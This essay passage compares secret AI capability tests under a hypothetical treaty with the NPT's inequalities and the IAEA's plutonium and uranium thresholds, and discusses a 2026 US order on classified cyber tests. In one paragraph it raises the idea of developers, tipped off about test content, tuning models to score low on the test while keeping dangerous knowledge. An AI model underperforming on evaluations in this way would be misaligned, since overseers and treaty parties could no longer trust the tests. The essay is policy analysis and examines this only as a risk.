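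Other diplomats have used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to object to limits on enriching uranium. Article IV gives every party a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Some governments therefore want states without such plants to give them up permanently and buy fuel from a shared supply. Tannenwald reports that an Iranian ambassador applied the phrase to one such plan. At least eighteen countries were already enriching uranium when she wrote, and to many of the others the plan looked like a second sacrifice, after giving up nuclear weapons. South Korea, a close American ally, resented that the United States accepted the technology in Japan but not in South Korea. Parties to an AI treaty might feel a similar resentment if they agreed to a narrow test and the states that wrote it later added more tasks.

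Conservative critics of arms control, as Tannenwald describes them, doubt that the NPT's inequality affects what governments do. They think India, Iran and North Korea would have sought nuclear weapons however the five recognized nuclear states behaved, and that complaints about fairness are an excuse. She replies that states with no interest in the bomb regularly make the same complaints. That seems right, but it shows only that the complaints are sincere. It doesn't show that they change what governments do, and most of those states have stayed in the treaty.

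### Why most states joined anyway

Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, accepts that it is inherently unjust to let some states keep nuclear weapons and forbid them to others. He argues that for most countries, most of the time, this injustice is a far smaller threat than the further spread of the weapons. A country that has no plans for a bomb gains a good deal from its neighbours' promise not to build one.

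The negotiations support him. India and Sweden proposed package deals that would have tied non-proliferation to specific steps, including a ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of bomb material. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made clear that such conditions would make a treaty impossible. Sweden eventually gave way, and India refused to sign. The Mexican ambassador Jorge Castañeda, who introduced the wording that became Article VI, called it an "imperfect obligation".

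Some of America's allies resented the treaty, as non-aligned countries did. In 1967 the American national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told the Soviet ambassador that it was not easy to get nations to sign up to "third-class nuclear status". The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". West Germany and Italy objected to a permanent commitment, and the treaty initially ran for only 25 years. Harries regards this limit as a pressure valve, because it made the sacrifice look at least somewhat conditional. The parties removed the limit in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely. Harries considers the extension a clear gain for security, while Singh thought it had legitimised five arsenals in perpetuity.

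Tannenwald believes that states can accept unequal rules that have a principled basis. For the NPT, that basis was a bargain in which most states gave up the bomb and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to disarm. Pretorius and Sauer describe this arrangement as temporary discrimination. On Tannenwald's account, many non-nuclear states now see the treaty as a way for the nuclear powers to manage the status quo, so the original justification has weakened.

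### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties review the treaty every five years or so. Their latest conference, in New York, ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. According to diplomats who spoke to the Arms Control Association for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the fourth draft forward for adoption.

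The draft had already become much weaker on disarmament. According to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the negotiators removed or softened references to the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, a successor to New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces), and the principle that the NPT's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five nuclear-weapon states, which it says forced the removal of calls for them to begin negotiations and even of mild requests for transparency.

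Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises if they did not keep their own. The security think tank BASIC believes that governments increasingly treat the NPT's obligations as separable, and that this is weakening the treaty's authority.

If the founders of an AI treaty promise that the secret-holding states will later share the work of testing more widely, Article VI gives reason to doubt that promise unless it has a date and a measure of progress. Article VI has neither, and after 56 years the states that made its promise would not agree even to a document calling it urgent.

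### The argument about AI tests

The complaint that secret AI tests would repeat the inequality of the NPT can be reconstructed from this debate as an argument with five premises:

1. Whether the treaty covers a model depends on a capability test.
2. Only secret-holding states can write the test.
3. The result binds every party.
4. The other parties cannot check the test.
5. Power that others cannot check is unfair in the way that the NPT is unfair.

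If all five are true, a treaty built on secret tests would be unfair in the same way.

#### How much would depend on the secret test?

A treaty could avoid the problem by relying on a compute limit, as most of the published drafts do. It could also combine a compute limit with a capability criterion. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) proposes covering a model only if its training used at least about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and it has demonstrated abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. He bases this on banking rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, which imposed shared international standards only on banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.

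How a treaty combines its criteria determines what a rigged test could achieve. If a model must exceed a compute limit and also reach the threshold on a secret test, dishonest test writers could exempt a large model, but they could not bring a small one under the treaty. The universities' model in the earlier example would be safe from them if its training stayed within the compute limit.

Suppose instead that the treaty covers any model that reaches the threshold on any one of several tests. States that wrote the secret nuclear test dishonestly could bring a rival's model under the treaty, but they could not exempt one of their own if it reached the threshold on an openly written biology test. In both cases, the secret test has less influence over which models are covered than it would as the only criterion.

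Nuclear weapon design is one of the few areas where only states that hold secrets can write the tests, since outsiders already write good tests for biology and cyberattacks. This makes the complaint much narrower, but it still matters. If a rule covers any model that reaches even one threshold, a model could be covered because of the secret test alone, and its developer would gain nothing from the other tests being open.

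#### Could the duties be equal?

An AI treaty could apply the same rules to every state. *Haves and Have-Nots*, an essay from the New Paradigms Forum, suggests that the NPT may be unique in history because it generally prohibits the spread of a weapon while accepting that a few powers possess it. Under a rule based on capability, American, Chinese and Swiss models with the same dangerous ability would face the same restrictions. Stauffacher thinks safety rules should depend on what a system can do and not on who built it, and that this neutrality would allow rivals to agree on them.

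This is the best reply to the whole argument, and it removes the NPT's most obvious inequality. But the states that write a test could set a threshold that spares their own models. Article IX shows how easily a general rule can pick out particular states. It does not name the five, but everyone who read it in 1968 knew which states had exploded a bomb by the cutoff date. An AI treaty could do something similar by exempting every model released before it came into force.

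Raising the threshold would be a clumsy way for the states that write the tests to cheat. Suppose the best American model scores 70 on a secret nuclear test, the best Chinese model 65 and the universities' model 50. A threshold of 75 would exempt all three. As long as the states that write the tests have the strongest models, any threshold high enough to exempt those models would leave the treaty restricting nobody.

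A state that holds weapons secrets but has weak models would have the opposite temptation. If its best model scored 40, it could argue for a threshold of 45, which would restrain all its competitors without restraining itself, at least until its own models improved.

To favour the strongest models, the states writing the test would have to change the order of the scores. They could do this by choosing subjects that their own companies had already removed from their models' training data, or by telling those companies in advance what the test contained. A company with that information could make its model perform badly on the test questions while leaving most of the model's dangerous knowledge in place.

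The rules on how a developer releases a model could also reverse the order without anyone acting dishonestly. If a treaty adopted Anterola and colleagues' stricter treatment of open release, it could cover the universities' open model at 50 while a closed American model at 70 stayed outside. The universities would have some reason to suspect favouritism, and they couldn't tell whether they were right without knowing how the two risks had been weighed.

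The parties could make the threshold harder to manipulate by agreeing on it together before they know how any model has scored. But the states that write the test could still choose questions that suit their own models, so the reliability of equal duties depends on how well the parties can check the test.

#### Would rivals check each other?

Outsiders can partly check a secret test without reading it, for instance by running their own tests on the same model. But some of the better-placed checkers are inside the group. The United States and China are rivals in AI and in nuclear weapons, and each would have the knowledge and the motive to expose a test that favoured the other. If Chinese weapons scientists accepted an American question as fair, Brazil would have evidence of its fairness that the United States could not provide alone.

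The NPT would probably not prevent such an exchange. Its ban on helping others make weapons covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, and China and the United States are both nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. Secrecy would be the greater obstacle, because neither government is likely to want the other to learn what its questions about bomb design reveal.

The 2026 Review Conference offers some evidence that rivalry among the five nuclear-weapon states is a limited safeguard, because it did not stop them from protecting privileges they share. The five were badly divided. Russia pressed for the removal of text on North Korea's weapons, to South Korea's annoyance, and the United States had accused both Russia and China of carrying out nuclear tests. Yet according to Chatham House, all five worked to weaken the passages on their own disarmament.

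Rivalry would therefore protect fairly well against a test that favoured one secret-holding state, but poorly against a test that favoured all of them. A rule that was hard on open models would probably divide the United States and China, because China openly releases several of its leading models. An exemption for military models would more likely unite them. Mutual suspicion could also cause deadlock. If both governments had to approve every question, each could block a test that threatened its best model, and the treaty might end up with no nuclear test for AI models at all.

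#### Is it the same unfairness?

The comparison with the NPT is only partly right, even if nobody outside the group can check the test. The NPT allows five states to possess nuclear weapons. A secret test would allow the states that write it to judge whether other people's models, and their own, are too dangerous to leave unrestricted. If they judge honestly, that is a smaller privilege than possessing the weapons.

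The secret test is worse than the NPT in that its reach is harder to predict. Anyone can read Article IX and work out which duties a state has, but a developer facing a secret test cannot work out whether its next model will be covered, and may have spent a great deal on training before it finds out. Its government could read every word of a treaty that uses such a test, accept it, and still have little idea of what it had agreed to restrict.

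Secrecy in testing is easier to justify in principle than the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Non-nuclear states also want bomb designs to stay secret, and a published test could help somebody build a bomb. That is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not to let the states that write the tests choose the threshold, exempt their own military models, or withhold results from a country whose model exceeded the threshold.

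Harries's defence of the NPT might also apply to secret tests. A small country might fear an attack planned with AI more than it resents the people who write the test, and so prefer a questionable test to none. But the case for accepting an unequal bargain depends on the alternatives. In 1968 the superpowers refused to negotiate on other terms, whereas states negotiating an AI treaty could still choose a compute limit, which is cruder but involves no secret questions. Supporters of the secret test would need to show that it catches dangerous models a compute limit would miss, or clears harmless ones the limit would restrict, often enough to be worth the loss of trust.

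### States that do not fit the division

The argument so far has treated the world as divided into states with secrets and states without. Several countries make that division awkward.

South Africa is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state, but the scientists who built its former arsenal kept their knowledge. Few of them can still be working. South Africa has at least some claim to help write the tests if the criterion is knowledge, but none if it is status under the NPT.

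Disarmament would not end the inequality of a secret test. If the five nuclear-weapon states destroyed every warhead, they would fulfill the purpose of Article VI but would still be among the few states able to write and check questions about bomb design. The gap in knowledge would close only if the five lost that knowledge or other states learned to design bombs, which the NPT exists to prevent. Any time limit on the role of the five in an AI treaty would therefore have to apply to the testing arrangement itself. The parties could, for example, require the secret test to lapse after a fixed period unless a majority of states without the secrets voted to renew it.

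Another problem is that a committee open to every state with relevant secrets would admit North Korea but exclude Japan. North Korea has built nuclear weapons, so it must know things about their design that Japan, which has never built one, presumably does not. Few governments would accept such a committee. Japan has a sophisticated civilian nuclear industry and has pressed for disarmament since the NPT negotiations, though under American nuclear protection.

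Including North Korea might also conflict with the NPT. North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so they count as non-nuclear-weapon states under Article IX, whether or not North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was valid. If all nine nuclear-armed states wrote the test together, the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states would have to discuss bomb design with four states that Article I forbids them to help acquire nuclear weapons.

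Limiting the committee to the five would avoid this, but it would mean using the 1967 date to decide who judges AI models. Members could instead be chosen for their trustworthiness as well as their knowledge. Most governments would probably want that, but somebody would have to decide who is trustworthy, and the secret-holding states could no longer justify their position by expertise alone. A trusted state without secrets, such as Japan, could reasonably ask for a role.

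### Trading restrictions for access

Stauffacher starts from a different complaint, that most countries have little access to advanced AI. He expects them to reject any binding treaty on extreme risks if the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He therefore wants states to negotiate a single bargain through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which they would accept restrictions on the most dangerous systems and receive help using AI for peaceful purposes.

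He takes the structure from Article IV of the NPT and also treats that article as a warning, because many people in developing countries believe that the nuclear powers never properly delivered on it. To be credible, he argues, the help with AI must be real, funded and early. He proposes three forms of it:

- help for countries to adapt existing open models to their own languages, legal systems, farming and health care
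- shared regional computing centres, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN
- public funding for open models that anyone can build on, such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities developed and published with its weights, data and training methods

The bargain would give states without secrets a better reason to join, and early funding would be easier to verify than a promise of eventual disarmament. It would not help those states check a test, so a country could receive a computing centre and still not know whether the ruling on its model was honest. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review the threshold on a fixed schedule, which would move that job away from the weapons states. He does not discuss secret tests, and a panel without access to the questions would have trouble interpreting a score.

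The two halves of the bargain also conflict, because the openly released models central to the access that Stauffacher promises are the ones a capability test might treat most severely. Apertus closely resembles the universities' model in the disputed example. If a secret test brought a successor to Apertus under the treaty, its developers might have to stop distributing it, and every country that had built on it would lose part of what it had received for joining. The states that wrote the test would then have some control over both sides of the bargain. Non-nuclear states had a similar experience with uranium enrichment. They believed Article IV had given them a right to it, and the nuclear powers later tried to narrow that right. An AI treaty could reduce the risk by guaranteeing a similarly useful replacement whenever a ruling withdrew an open model.

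### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the NPT is the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no scarce ingredient comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium that a group of states could control, since advanced chips get smuggled and competitors will eventually learn to make them. And its strategic value increases gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

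These are mainly reasons to doubt that an NPT for AI would work. Someone can accept all of them and still worry that it would be unfair, and two of them make that worry more serious. Under the NPT, a state that gives up the bomb keeps its right to nuclear power stations, but a model's dangerous and useful parts can't be separated so cleanly. If a treaty restricted the universities' model because of the information about bombs it contained, it would also restrict its use in hospitals and schools. Whoever wrote a narrow nuclear test would therefore have power over a great deal that has nothing to do with weapons.

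AI becomes more valuable gradually, which has a similar effect. A model's ability lies somewhere on a scale, so somebody has to choose the point at which it becomes too dangerous. The AI Frontiers commentators see this as a reason to abandon nuclear-style controls. It also gives whoever chooses that point more discretion than Article IX left to anyone, because whether a state had exploded a nuclear device by a given date is a yes-or-no question.

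Their argument about scarce ingredients is right about chips but applies less well to the tests. States with weapons secrets have kept at least some knowledge of bomb design from the public for decades, and a government can keep test questions secret without controlling the supply of AI chips. An AI treaty could therefore fail to limit the spread of dangerous models and still let a few governments decide which models count as dangerous.

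The commentators would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. Members of these bodies need to be able to read the standards they apply, so a classified test would fit badly. Following this advice would probably mean leaving bomb design out when deciding which models the treaty covers, and relying on compute limits or on tests that outsiders can write. The treaty would then cover models that could help with bomb design only if one of those other measures applied to them.

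## Nuclear safeguards figures that rested on weapons knowledge

States without nuclear weapons are already subject to technical judgements that they cannot fully check. The IAEA inspects their nuclear plants using an official figure for how much material a bomb requires, although the true minimum was a military secret when the agency adopted that figure. The United States has also told countries that recycle plutonium from power stations that this plutonium could be used in weapons, and cited a secret nuclear test as proof. Governments accepted the IAEA's figure with little objection, but parts of the nuclear industry still dispute the American claim.

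### The significant quantity

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of that isotope. For less enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon. The figures allow for material lost in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that people often mistake them for the minimum a bomb needs.

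The figures set a target for inspectors, who should be able to notice the loss of one significant quantity within a set time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives this time as one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has never been in a reactor, three months if the material is in used fuel, and a year for less enriched uranium. A smaller significant quantity would require finer measurements and more visits. Moore expects that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would make inspections about twice as frequent.

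In practice, the targets vary with the type of plant. At a typical power reactor, inspectors count fuel assemblies and look for a single missing one, which contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. At a large plant that handles powders and liquids, their measurements may not be precise enough to detect the loss of a whole significant quantity. The IAEA acknowledged this in a booklet from the early 1980s, and added that it also had to consider what it could reasonably ask of the plant's operator.

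#### Where the figures came from

The IAEA credits the figures for weapons material to the United Nations' *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). Twelve experts finished the report in October 1967, nine months before the NPT opened for signature. The General Assembly had asked what nuclear weapons would do if anyone used them, and what acquiring them would mean for a state's economy and security. The amounts of material used in the inspection rule seem to come from an annex on the cost of warheads.

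Eight of the twelve experts came from countries without nuclear weapons: Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Norway, Poland and Sweden. The others came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. They all served in a personal capacity, and their report was unanimous.

This may be a weaker precedent for sharing the work than it looks, because the members did not all know the same things. The Mexican member directed a programme in genetics and radiobiology, and the Nigerian member ran an institute of social and economic research. Neither job would have taught them how much plutonium a bomb requires. The Swedish member, Martin Fehrm, headed his country's defence research institute, which had studied how Sweden might build a bomb, so he could probably judge the figure for himself. Some of the eight may therefore have endorsed the figure on trust.

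The IAEA's model agreement for inspections under the NPT refers to "significant quantities" without saying how much that is. The agency left the numbers to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical specialists. According to Cochran, the group worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 submitted estimates that it described as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The IAEA conceded in its booklet that such numbers "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and depended partly on policy. The agency said it would use the estimates until it had developed better ones, and it still uses them.

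Governments seem to have asked few questions. In June 1990 the British MP Dawn Primarolo asked the energy secretary whether he had agreed to the criteria behind the significant quantity. In a written answer (Hansard, 1990), the minister Tony Baldry referred her to the IAEA's glossary and said the agency's member states, including the United Kingdom, accepted the definition. He gave no technical reasons, though his government had built nuclear weapons for decades and presumably knew how accurate the figure was.

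### The challenge of 1994

In August 1994, German authorities had recently seized smuggled plutonium that they believed came from Russia. That month the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with a long record of research on nuclear weapons, announced that the figures for weapons material were about eight times too high. It wrote to the IAEA's Director General asking for an eightfold cut, and two of its staff set out the technical case in a report. In the version revised the following April, *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called the official figures technically indefensible.

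The two men had no access to secret files. Cochran, a physicist, told the New York Times that he had relied on his own calculations, a close reading of government documents, and conversations with weapons experts who would not let him name them. The American government had also relaxed its secrecy rules enough for its experts to acknowledge a plutonium figure of 4 kilograms, half the IAEA's figure.

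Cochran and Paine also criticized a footnote in the IAEA's booklet, which said that techniques available to nuclear-weapon states could reduce the amounts significantly but set these aside as special cases. They replied that the techniques were decades old and that much of the relevant information was public. They argued that because inspectors visit countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, the figures had to assume that such countries could do what the nuclear powers had done long before.

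They used an imaginary fuel plant to show why the number mattered. Each year about 15 kilograms of plutonium stays behind in the plant's machinery, and the operator can measure this residue only to within about 10 per cent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. With the official figure, the uncertainty takes about five years to approach one significant quantity and give the IAEA serious cause for concern. With the NRDC's figure, it exceeds one significant quantity within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the operator to shut the plant and clean it out.

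#### The replies

The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, quickly conceded to the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, though he did not endorse the factor of eight. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." He said they preferred the higher figures partly because of cost, since accounting for smaller losses could easily double the agency's annual inspection budget of $68 million.

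Bruno Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, replied formally in September. He agreed that the figures were more than 25 years old. He wrote that the IAEA had reviewed them repeatedly, each time considering the amount of material, its composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspection, and each time had found too little reason to change them. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a loss of any size, including a theft just below the significant quantity.

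People who had worked on nuclear weapons disagreed with one another. Ted Taylor, a former bomb designer at the Los Alamos laboratory, praised the NRDC for performing a public service. Carson Mark, who had run weapon design there for two decades, thought announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake" because, although a sophisticated state might manage with less material, it was not clear that terrorists could. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on nuclear arms, wanted a figure between the IAEA's and the NRDC's.

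Taylor and Mark both knew the secrets, so reading the secret files would not have settled their disagreement. Much of it was about which bomb-maker the rule should guard against. According to Moore, the US Department of Energy still uses 4 kilograms for plutonium while the IAEA uses 8 because they, too, make different assumptions about the adversary. An AI test involves a similar choice, since a score that would be alarming if the likely user were a trained engineer might mean little if the user were a novice. States without weapons secrets can argue about which of the two a treaty should guard against.

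The nuclear industry also objected. Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said that the NRDC's "hidden agenda" was to shut down the plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. She said the plants would need new instruments everywhere, at ruinous cost, even though nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site.

#### Why the figure survived

The NRDC got the IAEA to admit that its figures were too high, but the IAEA did not change them. Cochran was still making the same objection in 2005, and the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary lists the same values. Moore describes any change as politically charged because the agency is chronically short of money. If a state could divert enough material for a weapon without exceeding the current figures, he writes, safeguards arguably have a gap, and the IAEA should keep reviewing whether the risk is acceptable.

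There is a respectable case for leaving the significant quantity unchanged. Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, found the NRDC's criticism convincing for at least some purposes, but still valued the figure as a reference point that everybody had agreed on. It does not depend on a guess about how skilled a particular country's designers are. They also remarked that a White House official would find it much easier to get permission to cite the IAEA's figure than to ask American weapons intelligence for an estimate.

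Thirty-five years after the advisory group submitted its estimates, even these three specialists in the field could not fully explain the figure for uranium. They knew that a panel of experts had recommended it and that it included an allowance for losses, but they had seen no discussion of what kind of bomb the panel had in mind.

Secrecy was therefore only part of the problem. Outsiders with no clearance found a serious error, and the IAEA admitted it within days. The figure stayed in place mostly because of money and the preferences of the states under inspection, and the IAEA, to its credit, did not try to blame weapons secrets instead. If an AI treaty's technical body refused to change a threshold, the treaty's members would want to know whether the reason was a weapons secret or a shortage of inspectors. A body with secret tests could more easily pass off one as the other.

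### Plutonium from power reactors

Power reactors that run on uranium produce plutonium. A reprocessing plant can separate this plutonium from the used fuel so that reactors can burn it. This appeals to countries with little oil, gas or uranium of their own, but it also leaves them with stocks of plutonium. The danger of these stocks depends on whether a bomb would work with "reactor-grade" plutonium, which has a different mix of isotopes from the "weapon-grade" plutonium that military programmes prefer. If it would not, a country could say that its stockpile was only fuel.

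Victor Gilinsky, a US nuclear regulator whose 1977 remarks appear in *Findings on Plutonium*, admitted that the government had been slow to see the danger in its foreign customers' plans to reprocess fuel and store plutonium. He blamed a small group of export officials who had worked out of public view for twenty years, until India's 1974 nuclear explosion drew attention to them. He also complained that people had revived the idea that reactor-grade plutonium was unsuitable for weapons.

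Much money and policy depended on the answer. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and urged other countries to hold back too. Japan was about to start its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, and needed American consent because the fuel came from the United States. France, Britain and West Germany had reprocessing plants or plans for them. These governments had good reason to suspect that Washington's technical argument was meant to support its policy. The wider dispute over reprocessing continued in an international study of nuclear fuel from 1977 to 1980.

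In July 1977 the United States declassified the fact that it had successfully tested a weapon made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The disclosure did not end the argument. Jones (2013) observes in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used* that the details of the test became one of the most controversial parts of the dispute because the government had released so few of them.

#### What the United States released

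In 1994, the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* added that the explosion had a yield of less than 20 kilotons and that Britain had supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement. The department withheld the exact yield, the quantity of plutonium and its isotopic composition, on the grounds that these could help countries trying to build a bomb.

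That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but the doubters most needed to know the plutonium's composition. The current American classification has a category called "fuel-grade" between weapon-grade and reactor-grade. Congressional researchers found no official reference to this scheme before 1981, so plutonium that officials called reactor-grade in 1962 might be fuel-grade today. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, has maintained that the plutonium in the test came from lightly used fuel and was much closer to weapon-grade than plutonium from ordinary power stations. The American physicist Alexander DeVolpi asked in print in 1996 whether the government was covering something up.

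Jones has tried to work out the composition from published records of the reactors operating at the time, and concludes that the plutonium was reactor-grade by today's definition. The work is careful, but the conclusion is still an inference. The government could settle this part of the dispute by publishing one number, but has so far chosen not to.

The Department of Energy also supported the American claim by citing its large body of data from other nuclear tests and its ability to predict how a weapon would perform. If DeVolpi is right about the 1962 plutonium, the claim might still be true, but outsiders would find the remaining evidence even harder to check than the test.

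Some support for the American claim came from outside the government's files. Carson Mark, who opposed the NRDC over the significant quantity, published unclassified papers in 1990 and 1993 arguing that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in weapons. Sweden and Pakistan, neither of them among the five recognised nuclear powers, each considered using it at some point. This evidence makes the claim much more likely to be true than false, but it doesn't settle whether a country would choose such plutonium. The Department of Energy itself said that the material's greater radioactivity would complicate making and storing weapons, which doubters can fairly cite.

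#### What changed

The IAEA's rules make no allowance for reactor-grade plutonium. The 1967 estimate of 8 kilograms was for nearly pure weapons material, but the agency applies it to plutonium of almost any composition, except for a type used in long-lasting power sources. The nuclear industry therefore did not get the lighter inspection it wanted for power-station plutonium. The agency could take this position without accepting every detail of the American case, because its definition depends only on whether it can rule out a bomb.

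The United States had much less success in changing what other countries did. Japan opened the Tokai plant, and France and Britain continued to reprocess on a large scale. Britain expected to hold about 120 tonnes of separated plutonium by 2020, which is 15,000 significant quantities. The argument has also continued. In 2018, a Japanese newsletter on plutonium dismissed the claim that Japan had enough of it for 6,000 bombs as a "fake story".

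Most non-nuclear states were equally unable to check the significant quantity and the American claim about reactor-grade plutonium. They probably reacted differently to the two because any error would have harmed different people. A significant quantity that was too high meant fewer inspections, so the inspected states had little reason to complain, but if the United States was wrong about plutonium, they were giving up a fuel source for nothing. Two cases can't prove a general rule, and the cost of more inspections would also have given governments a reason to accept the official figure. Still, it would be rash to cite the quiet acceptance of the significant quantity as evidence that states will accept a secret AI test that goes against them.

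Complaints would also be a poor guide to how good such a test was. A threshold that let dangerous models through might please every developer and cause no protest, while one that correctly caught a popular model would probably cause years of argument.

### How a threshold for AI would differ

Weapons knowledge went into choosing the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium, but a plant operator in Japan can apply it without that knowledge, using ordinary instruments, and predict what an inspector will find. A secret AI test would require secret knowledge for every model, at least to mark the answers on weapon design, so member states would have to trust a long series of judgements instead of one number.

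The significant quantity also has a more limited effect than the AI threshold would. Non-nuclear states must accept inspection however little material they have, and the figure mostly affects how closely inspectors look, so an error makes inspection somewhat too lax or too strict. The AI threshold would determine whether a treaty applied to a model, so a model just above it could face heavy restrictions while one just below it faced none. Pellaud's defence, that inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss of any size, would not work for such a threshold.

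The tests in an AI treaty would also need revising more often than the IAEA's significant quantity, or they would soon measure very little. The amount of plutonium a given bomb needs does not change from year to year, although designers can learn to use less, and the IAEA has kept its figures for almost half a century. A test of AI ability could become outdated in months, because people find better ways to draw answers out of a model and connect it to new tools.

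Outsiders could at least run their own tests on an AI model. The doubters of 1977 had no such option, because no government could check the American claim directly without exploding a bomb, which the NPT forbids non-nuclear states to do.

Of the measures an AI treaty might use, a compute limit is most like the significant quantity. Governments with weapons secrets could test existing models in private and advise on where to set the limit, much as capability tests inform the compute limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Secret judgement would then be confined to one public number that everyone could plan around. That number could still be wrong and remain uncorrected. The IAEA has known since at least 1994 that its plutonium figure is too high, and the figure is still 8 kilograms.

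## The US government's classified AI tests as a present-day case

The United States has chosen a secret threshold for its own AI companies rather than a public compute limit. An order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 calls for classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and lets an intelligence chief decide how capable a model must be before the government gives it special attention.

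The US scheme is only a partial guide to how a treaty would work. It operates in one country, developers take part voluntarily (at least formally), and it covers hacking, not nuclear or biological weapons. It can show what officials do when they apply a secret threshold, but not how foreign governments would react if a treaty bound them to one.

### Section 3 of the order

In its third section, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), usually called Executive Order 14409, gave several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting other officials. The NSA, which breaks codes and intercepts foreign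 communications, is separate from the nuclear agency with similar initials that tested Claude.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive the model, and can work with the government to choose those partners. One stated purpose of this early access is to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

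Being able to ask in advance reduces a developer's uncertainty about a secret threshold, and a treaty could offer the same option. But a Swiss or Brazilian developer would then have to show an unfinished model to a foreign government, whereas an American company asks its own.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The order also lets the government share its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The research service thought the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. A company can announce that it has declined, and the review's 30-day limit is public, but nobody without a clearance can tell whether the criteria are too narrow.

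The White House told the main developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The universities' model in the earlier example would therefore not be tested, however good it was at hacking. This is a large gap, and it is hard to defend on grounds of danger, because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

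### How voluntary the scheme is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and seven weeks before the classified tests were due, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive on its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive ended public access to both models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against four parts of the government. The department relied on a power over exports that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. Americans lost access too, although the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, described the measure as a ban on foreigners. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA also lost access. The department lifted the last controls on 30 June.

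A report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) apparently prompted the decision. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials relied on no formal test and no agreed threshold. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. This is a point in favour of the classified tests, because a threshold fixed beforehand, even a secret one, would have made it harder for officials to make up a reason afterwards.

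Two weeks later OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached much the same view of the order.

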